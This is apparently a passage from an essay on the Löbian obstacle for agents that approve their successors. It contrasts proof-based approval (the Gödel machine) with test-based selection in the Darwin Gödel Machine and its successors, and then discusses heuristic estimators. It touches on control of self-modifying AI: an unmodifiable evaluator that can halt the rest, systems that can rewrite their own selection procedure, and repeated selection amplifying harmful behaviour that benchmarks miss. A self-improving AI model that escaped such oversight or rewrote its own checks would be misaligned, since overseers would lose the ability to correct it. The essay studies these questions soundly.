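Neither system can prove the statement in the last row. A proof of ¬▷⊥ would lead to a contradiction by Löb induction, just as a proof of κ > 0 would by Löb's theorem. A system that could rule out κ = 0 could trust itself without restriction at least once, which is enough to derive a contradiction.

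The two differ in who can choose the number. In the adequacy proof, we reason in Rocq and can pick any stage n, so the result covers every finite run. We can also choose κ freely when we reason about Tκ from outside. But the agent reasons in Tκ, has no outer system, and knows only that κ is some number, possibly 0.

The countdown also works better for some goals than for others. The goal that the world stays safe for κ steps requires nothing when κ = 0. A contrasting goal is that somebody presses a button at most κ steps from now. The parent might leave this to its successor, which acts one step later.

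1. The successor proves that its action leads somebody to press the button at most κ steps after it acts.
2. If κ > 0, the parent may conclude that this happens at most κ − 1 steps after the successor acts, which is at most κ steps from now.
3. If κ = 0, somebody must press the button right now, and the parent hasn't done so.

The parent cannot rule out κ = 0, so it can't approve the plan and has to press the button itself. This prevents procrastination, but only because the agent can't delegate the goal at all.

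The countdown works for a goal if the goal is automatically true at 0 and if one checked step, together with the goal for κ − 1, establishes the goal for κ. Iris's weakest precondition has the same form. It requires nothing at stage 0 and one more safe step at each later stage, so it expresses safety but not termination. Transfinite Iris recovers termination by using ordinals as stages, but the same change is harder to make in Tκ because the infinite ordinal ω has no predecessor to serve as κ − 1.

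### Approving a successor by testing it

The obstacle concerns agents that demand proof, which nobody has to build. The best-known design of this kind is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, which rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected utility. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), implementing it was not feasible until agents based on large language models arrived, and one of these, the Darwin Gödel Machine, dropped the proof requirement.

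Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave up proof for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. They argue that, for most changes to an AI system, nobody can prove in practice that the change will help. An extra testing tool, for example, may help a coding agent that runs on one language model and confuse an agent that runs on another. Even a parent agent with a perfect solution to the Löbian obstacle would be unable to prove that such a change helps.

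Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model stays fixed, but the agent can rewrite the program. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the records of its own tests, proposes an improvement and implements it in a copy of its code. The new agent then tries to solve programming tasks from a benchmark, starting with 10 and continuing with more if it does well. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

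After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20% for the first agent. The improvements also held with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer language model than the one used in the search. With it, the first agent's program solved 19% of the tasks and the best agent's program solved 59.5%. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected those two ancestors, and their line would have ended before it produced the best agent.

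These tests measure how often an agent solves tasks of a certain kind. They don't show how it behaves on other tasks, or whether it does harm that the benchmark doesn't record. Zhang and colleagues call benchmark gains a necessary but insufficient indicator and warn that repeated selection could amplify bad behaviour that the benchmark misses. They also assume that an agent that scores better on coding is better at modifying itself. They ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

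Rare failures are a problem for long chains of successors. Suppose a successor passes all 200 of its independent safety tests. At the usual 95% confidence level, this shows only that it fails in less than about 1.5% of such situations. If each of 80 successors in a row had a 1.5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be about 70%. A proof by Löb induction doesn't weaken in this way, because it covers every round at once. A similar problem arises in the tiling result for approximately right agents, which requires their errors to shrink towards zero.

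We can also replace check in the guard program above with a test suite. The proof that guard is safe then works until it needs fact 2, which we would have to replace with an estimate of how often a bad worker passes the tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles this version of guard. Its agents can rewrite themselves but not the procedure that selects them and maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems might keep an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it.

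By contrast, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that in Hyperagents, a later system, the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a score for a whole clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. This is closer to how the Gödel machine takes long-term consequences into account, but the score is still an estimate from observed results.

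Some arguments fall between proof and testing, giving good reasons to believe a statement without settling whether it is true. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) contrast a proof checker with what they call a heuristic estimator. A proof checker gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof or disproof. A heuristic estimator always gives a best guess and revises it as it receives further arguments. It treats two events as independent when nothing is known about how they are related.

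An agent with such an estimator could give weight to its successor's arguments without a reflection principle, but its confidence could collapse. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of primes x and x + 1. If we treat the primality of x and x + 1 as independent, we expect infinitely many such pairs, with probability 1. Then we notice that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. When we assigned probability 1, we ignored the chance that somebody would notice this. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator that had them all.
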